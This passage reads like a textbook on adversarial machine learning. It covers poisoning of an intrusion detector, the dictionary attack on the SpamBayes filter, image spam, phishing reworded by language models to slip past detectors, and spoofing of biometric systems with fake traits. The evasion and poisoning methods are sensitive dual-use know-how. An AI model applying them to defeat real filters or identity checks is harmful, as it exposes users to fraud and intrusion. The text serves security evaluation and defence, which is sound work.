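
Evenness is still only a rough guide. Demontis and colleagues also tested detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but cannot remove them without breaking the file. One classifier withstood this attack better than the standard SVM although its weights were less even. E did not reflect this advantage because it treats additions and removals alike. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) compares evenness with the difficulty of evasion for 200 linear classifiers and concludes that evenness may be a poor measure of security, possibly because it ignores how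 the data are distributed. For example, a large negative weight does not help a spammer whose emails already contain the word. Simulating the attack takes such details into account.

### Poisoning an intrusion detector

Some intrusion detectors compare network traffic with a database of known intrusions, so they miss new ones. Anomaly detectors instead learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic deviates from it. They retrain periodically on packets collected during operation to keep up with changes in normal traffic. Nobody labels these packets, and the operator assumes they are normal, perhaps after filtering out known intrusions, so an attacker can influence the training data.

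The detector that Biggio and colleagues studied describes each packet by 256 numbers, the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in its contents. It is a one-class SVM, which learns from examples of normal traffic only. Such a classifier gives a packet x the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

and raises an alarm if the score is negative. The xᵢ are the training packets, and the learning algorithm sets their weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. The exponential term measures similarity. It is 1 for two packets with identical byte frequencies and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The designer chooses γ, which determines how quickly it falls.

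The attacker wants as many intrusions as possible to pass as normal, which is again an indiscriminate integrity violation. The attacker's knowledge is limited to the features and the fact that the detector is a one-class classifier. The attacker doesn't know the training data or the parameters and gets no feedback from the detector, but can add packets with any content to the training traffic, up to a share p_max of the total. Biggio and colleagues varied p_max from 0 to 50% because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the training data.

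The attacker's best strategy is to add packets with the same byte frequencies as the planned intrusions. The attacker can make such a packet by shuffling the bytes of an intrusive one. This keeps the frequencies the same but makes the packet harmless, so a filter for known intrusions is unlikely to remove it. Later the attacker sends the real intrusion unaltered.

For normal traffic, Biggio and colleagues used packets that a web server had received over several days in 2006. They trained the detector on 20,000 packets from the first day and tested it on 20,000 from the second day and 205 packets from real intrusions. They compared two settings, γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01.

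Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. But its performance dropped so sharply under poisoning that it was the worse choice once about 1% of the training data was poisoned. With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until the poisoned share exceeded 30%, and then declined very slowly.

This happens because γ controls how far each training packet's influence reaches. For two packets whose squared distance is 10, the similarity is exp(−5), or about 0.007, with γ = 0.5, and exp(−0.1), or about 0.9, with γ = 0.01. At the higher setting, the score forms a separate peak around each training packet, including the poisoned ones, so an intrusion with the same byte frequencies as a poisoned packet scores high. At the lower setting, the score is smooth and depends on where most of the training packets lie, so a small group of unusual packets can't raise it much in their own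 region.

The 1% figure is worrying because it is only about 200 packets added to 20,000. But the experiment gave the attacker the best possible case, since the poisoned packets matched the test intrusions exactly, and Biggio and colleagues chose the two settings to make the contrast clear. The result shows that a conventional test can mislead a designer, but it does not establish that 0.01 is a safe value for other detectors. It also does not cover an attacker who shifts a detector gradually over many updates.

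Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in security. For the intrusion detector, the setting that did better in the conventional test was much easier to poison.

### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Poisoning can also make a filter block legitimate messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. Their attack is an indiscriminate availability violation, in which the attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate email that the victim turns it off and sees all the spam. The attacker needs to know only the language of the victim's email. He can write anything in the body of his emails but not in the headers, and the victim correctly labels all of them as spam before retraining the filter.

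SpamBayes scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate email:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam emails that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate emails that do. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the most informative scores in an email to classify it as legitimate, spam or unsure.

Each word is scored separately, and raising a word's score never makes an email look more legitimate. The attacker therefore does best by including every word that might appear in the victim's email, and a dictionary is a practical approximation. Suppose a filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a rare word occurs in 2 of the spam emails and 18 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.1. After 101 attack emails containing the word, the fraction of spam that contains it rises from 2/5,000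 to 103/5,101, and its score rises to about 0.85. A more common word with the same initial score, occurring in 50 spam and 450 legitimate emails, rises only to about 0.25. The attack most strongly affects the scores of rare words that would otherwise mark an email as legitimate.

Nelson and colleagues added attack emails to a training set of 10,000 emails. Using the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, worked better than using an English dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training emails, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate emails. The attack needs few emails, but their length makes it easier to notice. When they made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together.

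A more focused version blocks a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, for example the competitor's name and products. In a test with 20 target emails and 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that tests each new email before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the email and rejects the email if it causes too many additional errors on a set of known messages. In a preliminary test, this defence caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack, because that attack targets an email that has not arrived yet. A second defence, which adjusted the thresholds after each training round, classified most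 legitimate email correctly but left almost all spam in the "unsure" category.

### Image spam

Real spammers have changed their messages more than these experiments allowed. At first they misspelled typical spam words and added harmless ones, much as the simulated attacker did. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), in 2005 they began to put the whole message in an attached image, where a text filter could not read it.

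After a flood of such emails in 2006 and 2007, companies and researchers started to block known spam images by their digital signatures and to extract text from suspicious images with optical character recognition (OCR). Spammers responded by adding random noise, which changed the signatures and made the text unreadable for OCR. Researchers then trained classifiers on visual features that distinguish spam images from ordinary attachments. Image spam declined, but Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, consider the cause debatable. The countermeasures may have deterred spammers, or the images may have become too expensive to produce and send.

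Putting the text in an image has the same effect on a word-based filter as disguising every suspicious word. An email with none of the listed words scores −1 on the example filter, which is just the constant, and goes to the inbox. A designer who limited n_max because disguised words are hard to read would underestimate this attack, since the reader of an image sees the original wording.

The trick is still in use. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 phishing emails that users had reported to a French organisation in 2024. (Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or money.) In 47% of them, the main message was in an image. Another 15% or so contained legitimate-looking text, such as news articles, hidden from the reader, which is a variant of the old method of inserting good words. About 4% used invisible formatting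 code to break up words. The emails with text in images tended to get lower spam scores from the filter SpamAssassin, although this is only a correlation, found with one configuration of the filter.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger collection and found a lower share of emails with images. Of 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, about 6.5% contained images and about 4.8% contained PDF files. The study counted only images sent with the email, and the two studies used different sources, so the figures are not directly comparable. Emails with PDFs had much shorter texts because the PDF usually contained the deceptive story, so a filter that reads only the email's text has little to examine.

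### Phishing emails rewritten by language models

The simulated spammer could change only a limited number of words because too many disguised words make an email unreadable. Large language models weaken this constraint because they can reword an entire message and keep it fluent. The attacker also does not need to know any weights.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which such rewording substantially reduced detection by Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint, and by SVMs and logistic regression. One reason may be that the reworded emails look more like ordinary mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that phishing emails written by language models are closer to legitimate emails in wording and context than older phishing emails are.

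The broadest comparison is *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested five academic and five industrial detectors without retraining them. It scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one that guesses. Nine of the ten detectors did worse on text from language models than on human-written text. SecureNet, the best on human-written text, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues caution that the two kinds of text came from different datasets, so the language models may not account for the whole difference.

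A second experiment avoids this problem by rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages in two ways. One method mainly replaced words with synonyms, and the other let a language model rewrite the message fairly freely. SecureNet scored 0.74 on the synonym versions and 0.46 on the freely rewritten ones, while another detector, ScamLLM, dropped from 0.57 to 0.01. SpamAssassin's score rose from 0.23 to 0.42, so free rewriting does not make phishing harder for every filter to detect.

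The freely rewritten messages that escaped the two strongest detectors contained fewer explicit cues than the messages the detectors caught. Login requests or account references were 36 to 38 percentage points less common, and urgent wording was about 15 points less common. This resembles removing heavily weighted words from a spam email, except that the request remains in different words.

Results also depend on which language model wrote the email. Chen and colleagues kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the model. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing emails from a DeepSeek model, while a detector called XGBoost caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's overall score on that set was only 0.20, so it was not a good filter despite its high detection rate.

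*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its detectors process the text more thoroughly before classifying it, and reportedly remained resilient to phishing emails from ChatGPT and Llama. Success against these two is weak evidence that the detectors would catch emails from other language models, because the choice of model mattered so much in Chen and colleagues' tests.

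## What changes when the classifier verifies identity

Like a spam filter, a biometric verifier computes a score and compares it with a threshold, so a designer can describe its attackers in the same way, by their goals, knowledge, capabilities and strategies. *Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier work on biometric security in these terms. A chapter of Russu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), presents the same analysis. Most of the framework applies to biometrics, but some assumptions that are reasonable for email do not hold for faces and fingerprints.

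| | Spam filter | Intrusion detector | Biometric verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | To get spam delivered, or to make the filter block legitimate email | To make intrusions pass as normal traffic | To pass as a particular person, to lock that person out, or to learn their template |
| Training data | Thousands of emails with labels | Packets collected during operation, usually without labels | A few samples from each user, plus samples from many other people for training the feature extractor |
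| What the attacker can change | The words and images in an email | The contents and number of packets | The trait shown to the sensor, or the data sent on from it |
| What limits the change | Readers must still understand the offer | The intrusion must still work | The sensor must capture the fake, and the fake must pass any test for a living person |
| Feedback | Whether test emails reach an account behind the same filter | Often none, or a refused request | Acceptance or rejection, and sometimes the matching score |

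### A small training set for each person

A biometric system learns in two stages. The developer first trains the feature extractor on samples from many people. Each user's enrolment samples then form a second training set.

The second training set, the samples that make up a user's template, is tiny. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the attacker controlled 1% of 10,000 training emails. If a template is the average of five pictures, a single false picture makes up 20% of the data. But it is harder to get a false picture into the template than an email into a spam filter's training set, because anyone can send an email, whereas a system that updates its templates learns only from samples that already match the existing template well.

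Each new user also adds a new class, whereas a new email is just another example of spam or legitimate mail. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) studies systems that check scanned signatures and train a separate classifier for each user. Its description of an attacker's knowledge therefore states separately whether the attacker has any signatures from the target, since someone may have thousands of other people's signatures and none of the target's.

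### Impersonation and disguise

An impostor usually attempts a targeted integrity violation: they want to enter one person's account, so their sample has to score high against that person's template. A spammer, by contrast, doesn't care which legitimate email an advertisement resembles.

If any account will do, the attacker can look for an easy one. Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002), in *Biometrics 101*, point out that each user has their own false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate. Researchers on voice recognition call users who are easy to imitate "lambs". A single FAR for the whole system doesn't show how much easier lambs are to impersonate. Suppose that a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 990 have an FAR of 0.05% and ten lambs have an FAR of 5%. The average is about 0.1%, so an impostor who picks a name at random succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. One who knows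 who the lambs are succeeds once in 20, even without a fake trait.

Some attackers want to avoid being recognised. A watch-list system compares passers-by with stored pictures of wanted people, and a wanted person tries to score low against their own picture. According to Bolle and colleagues, disguise is easier than impersonation because an impostor has to hide their own appearance and also reproduce someone else's. Adler gives the example of covering one eye to defeat a program that looks for faces with two eyes. Changing makeup or glasses often worked too, though Adler noted that better algorithms had made such tricks much less effective.

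Hafemann and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they altered signature images from four datasets. Small changes usually got a genuine signature rejected, even when the attacker had neither the trained classifier nor the signatures used to train it. Getting a forgery accepted was harder and usually required noticeable changes.

A watch-list also reverses the consequences of the two kinds of error. A failure to match at an office door shuts out a legitimate user, which is an availability violation, but at a watch-list camera it lets a wanted person through, which is an integrity violation. Raising the threshold therefore makes the door harder to enter but the watch-list easier to evade. A designer needs a separate security evaluation for each application, even if both use the same matcher.

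### The sensor

The simulated spammer could change a feature from 0 to 1 by typing a word. An impostor can influence an embedding only indirectly, by presenting an object, such as a photograph or a mask, that the camera and feature extractor turn into numbers.

The attack that is best in theory may therefore be difficult to carry out. An attacker who knows the matcher can calculate which features would score highest, but must then find an object that produces them. Russu notes that this step can be hard and that the solution depends on the application. The step is fairly easy for face systems that use principal component analysis, which describes each face as a weighted sum of standard pictures. The attacker can add up the pictures using the calculated weights and print the result. More complicated feature extractors require less direct methods.

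Printing and photographing a picture also alter it, so small changes may disappear, but they don't always. Hafemann and colleagues mention an experiment in which a classifier still got altered images wrong after researchers printed and photographed them.

The sensor also lets the designer defend the system by checking for signs of a living body, such as perspiration on a fingertip or blinking eyes, whereas a spam filter has no comparable test for words. In digital injection, an attacker avoids both this test and the physical limits by feeding data in behind the sensor.

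### Public and permanent traits

Huang and colleagues consider the training data the part of a classifier that a designer can most reasonably assume to be secret. For face verification this is one of the weakest assumptions, because attackers can often find pictures of the victim on a social network. People also leave fingerprints on things they touch, and anyone nearby can record a voice. The attacker may not have the exact samples from enrolment, but the verifier is built to accept similar ones.

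A user can replace a leaked password but not a stolen biometric trait, such as a face. A stolen trait also puts its owner at risk on every system that uses it. Adler points out that people complain both that traits are not secret and that a stolen trait is compromised for good, though the second complaint implies that the trait was secret before. The two complaints can be partly reconciled because some traits are harder for an attacker to copy than others, and a stolen database may supply good samples from people whom the attacker could never have photographed or followed. In any case, a system is safer if it does not depend on keeping the trait secret.

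Stored templates are harder to protect than stored passwords. A server can keep only a scrambled version of a password, scramble whatever the user types the same way, and check that the results match exactly. Samples of the same biometric trait vary too much for this check. *Biometric Template Security* (Jain, Nandakumar and Nagar, 2008) shows two impressions of one finger from different days. One has 33 minutiae and the other 26, and they share only 16. Standard encryption turns even a small difference into a completely different result, so a matcher cannot compare encrypted versions. It has to decrypt the stored template first, which exposes the template at every login.

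One alternative is a cancellable template. The system transforms the features with a key or PIN, stores only the result, and transforms each new sample in the same way before comparing them. If someone steals the template, the operator can replace it with one based on a new key. Jain and colleagues set four requirements for such schemes:

- Nobody can link a person's templates across databases.
- The operator can cancel a stolen template and issue another from the same trait.
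- Nobody can feasibly recover the original template from the protected one.
- Protection does not make recognition less accurate.

Researchers writing in 2008 knew of no scheme for transforming biometric features that combined provable security with acceptable accuracy. Even an ideal scheme would not stop a fake made from a photograph, because the system would transform the fake's features just as it does the real ones. The attacker would fail only if the user also had to supply a key that the attacker did not have.

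### Eleven points of attack

Traditional security analysis starts from the places where an attacker could interfere with a system. Ratha and colleagues identified eight such points in 2001, and Jain and colleagues later sorted them into four groups. The 2015 review by Biggio and colleagues added points 9 to 11 to cover systems that combine several scores or update their templates. Point 9 is the fusion rule, which combines the matching scores into one score that the system compares with the acceptance threshold. Point 10 is the update threshold, and point 11 is the update policy, which determines how an accepted sample changes the template.

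| Group | Points of attack | Typical attacks | Ordinary defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1. Sensor | Showing a fake trait | Tests for a living person; combining several traits with a secure fusion rule |
| Channels | 2. Sensor to feature extractor; 4. Feature extractor to matcher; 7. Database to matcher | Replaying recorded data, sending artificial features, altering a template on its way | Encryption, timestamps, challenge and response, physical isolation |
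| Algorithms | 3. Feature extractor; 5. Matcher; 8. Final decision; 9. Fusion rule; 10. Update threshold; 11. Update policy | Installing malicious software, exploiting programming errors | Secure programming, specialised hardware |
| Database | 6. Stored templates | Stealing, replacing or deleting templates | Template encryption, cancellable templates |

Encryption alone does not secure a channel, because an attacker can record the encrypted message from a genuine login and send it again later without reading it. A timestamp inside the message lets the receiver reject old recordings. In a challenge-and-response scheme, the system asks for something new each time, such as a spoken phrase that it has just chosen.

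Physical isolation, such as keeping the sensor, matcher and template on one smart card, removes the exposed channels. The user then has to carry the card, and Jain and colleagues warn that a thief may be able to extract the template from it. NIST's current identity guidelines also include requirements for detecting digital injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

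An attacker who replaces the matcher's program can make it return any score. Sometimes the attacker can instead use a fault in the original program. Jain and colleagues describe a matcher that always wrongly accepts one particular input. If no real finger produces that input, users will never notice the fault, but an attacker who can send features directly to the matcher can exploit it every time.

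The damage from an attack on the database depends on what access the attacker has. Someone who can change the database can add their own fingerprint to another user's templates and then log in normally as that user, or delete a template to shut its owner out. Someone who can only read it can make fakes from the templates or replay them to the matcher. They can also use the templates for other purposes, such as searching a police database to identify the owner of a fingerprint template stolen from a bank.

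The number eleven depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Bolle and colleagues, who included Ratha, also listed eleven points in 2002, but they included enrolment and the protected application and left out fusion and updating. Enrolment matters because someone who enrols under a false name will match that name's template from then on. Adler notes that even secure documents such as passports often depend on less secure ones, such as birth certificates.

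### The attacks regrouped by goal, knowledge and capability

The 2015 review by Biggio and colleagues regroups the attacks into three scenarios, because a designer cannot infer the attacker's goal, or the knowledge the attacker needs, from where an attack takes place.

In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to pass as a user and can manipulate data only at verification. The attacker usually shows the sensor a fake trait or bypasses the sensor by replaying a recorded image. This requires a sample of the victim's trait but may require very little knowledge of the system.

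In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the stored templates, most realistically by showing the system fakes that it accepts and learns from. The attacker may want to get their own trait into the victim's template, or to spoil the template so that the victim can no longer log in. They may know the templates, matcher, update rule and thresholds exactly, or have only estimates of them.

In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to discover a template from the system's answers, usually by hill climbing. This means changing a sample step by step and keeping the changes that raise its score. Biggio and colleagues treat privacy attacks mainly as preparation for one of the other attacks. *Secure Biometrics* (2013) separates security from privacy more sharply, defining a security breach as getting into a device and a privacy breach as learning all or part of the victim's trait. Either breach can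 happen without the other. An impostor who matches by accident gets in without learning the owner's trait, and a thief may learn someone's fingerprint but never use it to log in.

One of the regrouping's two main advantages is that designers must state what the attacker knows, which many earlier studies of biometric attacks had not done clearly. Russu gives the example of an attacker who has only a latent fingerprint, one that the victim left on a surface. This attacker's best strategy is to make a fake as similar as possible to that print, so the objective function measures the similarity between the two. An attacker who also knows the matcher and has several prints can calculate a better fake. Both attacks occur at point 1, but a test against the less informed attacker may underestimate the risk from the better informed one.

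Stating what the attacker knows also makes experiments easier to compare. In many tests of fake fingerprints, volunteers let the researchers take moulds of their fingers, which Russu classifies as perfect knowledge of the trait. A success rate from such a test does not directly apply to a thief who has only a smudged print from a glass.

The other advantage concerns the learning step. Poisoning and evasion attacks have different consequences, but a designer who looked only at the point of entry would treat them alike, because both can involve showing the same kind of fake to the same sensor. Once poisoning has made the attacker's face part of the victim's template, the attacker can get in without a fake. A test for a living person then offers no protection, because the attacker is one. The system also needs a defence that checks changes to the template.

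Russu somewhat overstates the case in writing that all earlier work had disregarded the weaknesses of the learning algorithms in biometric systems. In 2007, Adler described an attacker who enrols many noisy samples so that the system automatically lowers its threshold and accepts more impostors. Adler also mentioned that some matchers calculate a common threshold from all the enrolled data, and that an attacker might shift this threshold by enrolling specially designed samples. Both are poisoning attacks, although Adler discussed them under other headings. The framework's contribution is to connect such cases and provide a method for calculating the best attack from stated assumptions.

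It also suggests defences used elsewhere in machine learning, such as removing suspicious training data and training fusion rules to withstand manipulation. For privacy attacks, Russu mentions giving attackers deliberately imprecise or randomised answers. This is a form of security by obscurity, which Biggio and colleagues had contrasted with their own approach in 2014. Most of these defences were proposals for future research rather than tested features of biometric systems.

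### Break-ins without a classification error

The framework is much less useful against attacks that do not exploit a classifier's mistakes. Copying the template database requires breaking into a computer, and the precautions are the same as for any other valuable file. An attacker who overrides the final decision gets in no matter how accurate the matcher is. Adler describes door locks in which the sensor unit contains the whole biometric system and sends the signal that opens the door. Someone who can reach the wiring may be able to bypass the face or fingerprint check.

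Insiders pose a similar problem because some operators must be able to overrule the system, for example to admit a person who has no fingers to scan. Bolle and colleagues point out that an operator who colludes with an attacker can use the same power to let the attacker in. A robber can also force a genuine user to log in. The classifier is then correct to accept the user, since the trait is real, the person is alive and the claim of identity is true, even though the robber benefits.

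A designer can include such attacks in the framework by adding access to the database or the software to the attacker's capabilities. Russu does so, but sets malware aside as a rarer case and mentions insiders only briefly. Listing these attacks does little to help predict them. The data model cannot represent a bribed operator, because the operator changes no samples. A security evaluation that measures the FAR and GAR under simulated attacks would give the same result whether or not the operator was honest.

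Attack trees, which Adler recommends for complex systems, can cover both kinds of attack. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it on branches below, noting which steps are alternatives and which must all succeed. The analyst also estimates each step's cost or difficulty. In a standard example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting through the door, and can learn the combination by eavesdropping or bribery.

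Suppose that an attacker can get through an office door either by bribing a guard for $5,000 or by spending $3,000 on a mask made from free pictures of an employee. If better detection of fakes raises the cost of a successful mask to $20,000, the bribe becomes the cheapest attack, and the cost of getting in rises only to $5,000. Any further improvement to the face matcher would be wasted until the company dealt with the guard.

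Simulated attacks can help the analyst estimate how difficult a mask attack is, but estimating the cost of bribing a guard requires other evidence. The routes can also be connected, since a stolen template may give an attacker the information needed to make a better fake. A designer who considers theft plausible should therefore repeat the evasion test with an attacker who knows the template.

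## Fake traits and systems that combine several biometrics

An impostor who cannot break into the computers behind a biometric system has to deceive its sensor, usually with a fake trait. To simulate such attacks, a designer has to decide which traits the attacker can fake and how closely the fakes match the real ones.

These questions matter most for multimodal systems, which combine several biometrics. For years, many researchers believed that such systems inherently resist fakes, because an attacker who can copy a face may not also be able to copy a fingerprint.

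### The argument for combining traits

For a door that checks both face and fingerprint, the argument runs as follows:

1. The door opens only if the face and the fingerprint both match.
2. An impostor's own face and fingerprint do not match the victim's templates.
3. The impostor therefore has to fake both.
4. Faking two traits is harder than faking one, so the door is safer than one that checks a single trait.

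The second premise is nearly always true, because accidental matches are rare. The fourth is plausible, because the attacker needs a good sample of each trait. But *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (Akhtar, 2012) points out that the belief rested on intuition and on the better accuracy of combined systems, not on tests with fakes.

The first premise is weak because most multimodal systems use a fusion rule that combines the matching scores into one, instead of requiring two separate matches. Only the combined score has to reach the threshold, so a high score for one trait can make up for a low score for the other. Designers want this because it lets in a genuine user who has a wet finger or is standing in bad light.

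Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, add that a second biometric gives the attacker more points to attack. In their tests of a face and fingerprint system, faking either trait alone greatly increased the false acceptance rate (FAR). Rodrigues had studied the problem with other colleagues in 2009, and Johnson, Tan and Schuckers extended the tests in 2010 to a system that also used the iris.

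### How one good score outweighs a bad one

A widely used fusion rule, the likelihood ratio, asks how much more common a pair of scores is among genuine users than among impostors. The system accepts the claim if

p(s₁, s₂ | genuine) / p(s₁, s₂ | impostor) ≥ t

Here s₁ is the face score, s₂ is the fingerprint score and t is the acceptance threshold. The designer estimates both distributions from training data and usually assumes that the two scores are independent within each group. The ratio is then the product of one ratio for the face and one for the fingerprint.

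Suppose t is 100. A poor face score is ten times as common among impostors as among genuine users, so its ratio is 0.1. An excellent fingerprint score is 3,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, so its ratio is 3,000.

| Attempt | Face ratio | Fingerprint ratio | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 | accept |
| Impostor without a fake | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | reject |
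| Impostor with an excellent fake fingerprint | 0.1 | 3,000 | 300 | accept |
| Impostor with an excellent fake face | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | reject |

The impostor with the fake fingerprint is accepted, despite a face that looks nothing like the victim's, because the rule uses the wrong distribution of impostor scores. The designer estimated that distribution from zero-effort impostors, who present their own fingers. If all impostors did that, such a good fingerprint score would be overwhelming evidence of a genuine user. If the distributions of genuine and impostor scores are both right, no other rule accepts more genuine users at the same FAR.

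The example also shows why fooling the more accurate matcher can be more dangerous. The fingerprint matcher separates the two groups better, so its ratios are more extreme and the face matcher has less influence on the decision.

### A simulation with perfect fakes

The 2014 paper that set out the framework includes this case as a worked example. The attacker aims for a targeted integrity violation. The attacker knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but not the fusion rule or its parameters, and gets no feedback. Each impostor can fake one trait, and Biggio and colleagues ran the evaluation once with fake faces and once with fake fingerprints.

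The data came from a public NIST set of matching scores for 517 people. Each person has one genuine score per matcher and 516 impostor scores, one for each of the other people, which makes 266,772 impostor samples in total. Biggio and colleagues estimated the distributions for the likelihood ratio from 80% of the samples and tested the system on the rest.

They simulated fakes rather than making them, and assumed that each fake was perfect, meaning that it scored exactly as the victim's real trait would. To simulate a fake fingerprint, they replaced an impostor's fingerprint score with a genuine user's, drawn at random from the test data, and left the impostor's face score unchanged.

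A designer who looked only at ordinary performance might choose a threshold with an FAR of 0.001 and a genuine acceptance rate (GAR) of 0.90. At that threshold, the system accepted about 10% of impostors with a perfect fake face, 100 times the expected rate, and about 70% of those with a perfect fake fingerprint, 700 times the expected rate. The GAR stayed at 0.90 because fakes do not alter the scores of genuine users.

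Biggio and colleagues went a little too far in concluding that the combined system is no more secure than each of its matchers. By definition, a single matcher accepts perfect fakes as often as it accepts genuine users, so a fingerprint reader with a GAR of 0.90 would accept 90% of them. Adding the face check reduced this to 70%, a small improvement for a system that is supposed to require both traits. The exact percentages are uncertain, since a fifth of 517 people provides only about 100 genuine scores.

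### Tests with real fakes

Real fakes are not perfect, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic. Members of the same group had already tested this assumption in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012). They confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to fool a system that combines several, but also found that assuming a perfect fake can overstate the danger.

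Akhtar's thesis, from the same research group, gives detailed figures. The fake fingerprints were made of silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate, with the cooperation of the fingers' owners. The fake faces were photographs, printed or displayed on a screen. Some came from the same sessions as the system's own pictures, and others were personal photos users supplied, like those an attacker might find on a social network. No collection contained real and fake versions of both traits from the same people, so Akhtar paired faces and fingerprints at random to create "virtual" users and averaged the results over 25 runs.

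The table shows the share of attempts that the likelihood-ratio rule accepted when the threshold let in 0.1% of zero-effort impostors.

| Attack | Silicone fingerprints, personal photos | Latex fingerprints, photos like the system's own |
|---|---|---|
| Real fake face | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Simulated perfect face | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Real fake fingerprint | 10.0% | 56.2% |
| Simulated perfect fingerprint | 94.0% | 92.4% |
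| Both traits faked with real fakes | 9.2% | 57.5% |

For silicone, the simulation overestimated the success of fake fingerprints by a factor of nine. A designer who relied on it might reject a usable system or pay for protection against a minor threat. But even silicone raised the acceptance rate from 0.1% to 10%, and latex raised it to more than half. The objection is therefore right about the numbers, but the old argument still fails. The rates measured with physical fakes are probably too high as well, because the fingerprints' owners cooperated.

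Faking the face barely helped an attacker, alone or in addition to faking the fingerprint, because the face matcher was so much weaker than the fingerprint matcher that its score had little effect on the decision. The quality of the fake faces was not the cause, since photographs similar to the system's own pictures scored much like real faces. For those photographs, the perfect-fake assumption was realistic.

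Akhtar also compared combined systems with single matchers, using silicone fingerprints and good photographs. Faking both traits against the combined system was less likely to succeed than faking one trait against either matcher alone. Even so, the likelihood-ratio rule accepted 55% of the double fakes at a threshold where it accepted 0.31% of zero-effort impostors. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* similarly concluded in 2011 that combined systems are generally, but not always, more robust than single matchers. The old argument therefore holds only in part, because a second trait often helps somewhat but does not guarantee that the attacker must fake both.

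### A model of imperfect fakes

Testing with real fakes is slow and covers only materials already tried, so researchers looked for a way to simulate fakes of varying quality. *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* (Fumera, Marcialis and Roli, 2011) proposed an evaluation based on the strength of the fake. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) developed the idea into a model fitted to many earlier experiments.

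They had noticed that the scores of fakes always lay between those of zero-effort impostors and those of genuine users. The model produces a fake score by mixing the two:

S_fake = α · S_genuine + (1 − α) · S_impostor

S_genuine and S_impostor are scores drawn at random from the two groups. If α is 1, the fake is perfect, and if α is 0, it is no better than the attacker's own trait. With a genuine score of 0.8, an impostor score of 0.2 and an α of 0.4, the fake scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

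A fixed α could not reproduce the scores of fake fingerprints, most of which match poorly while a few match very well. The model therefore draws a new α for each attempt from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its mean follows from the average scores in an experiment:

mean of α = (average fake − average impostor) / (average genuine − average impostor)

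A similar formula gives the spread of α from the variances. Biggio and colleagues measured the "impact" of a type of fake by the probability that α exceeds 0.5. This differs from the probability that the system accepts the fake, which also depends on the matcher and the threshold.

| Type of fake | Mean of α | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints: silicone (2009 data), alginate | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Fingerprints: gelatin | 0.23 | 12.33% |
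| Fingerprints: silicone (2011 data), latex | 0.40 | 35.67% |
| Faces: personal photos, 3D masks | 0.38 | 0.01% |
| Faces: printed photos | 0.78 | 89.83% |
| Faces: photos on a screen | 0.91 | 98.75% |

The personal photos and masks had a low impact despite a mean α of 0.38, because their α varied so little that it almost never reached 0.5.

Biggio and colleagues report that fakes made the same way give similar values on different sensors and matchers. If so, a designer can use the values in the table to simulate that kind of fake on a new system without making any. But silicone appears in both the lowest and the highest group for fingerprints, so knowing the material is not enough to choose the values. The quality of the fakes or the kind of silicone may matter just as much.

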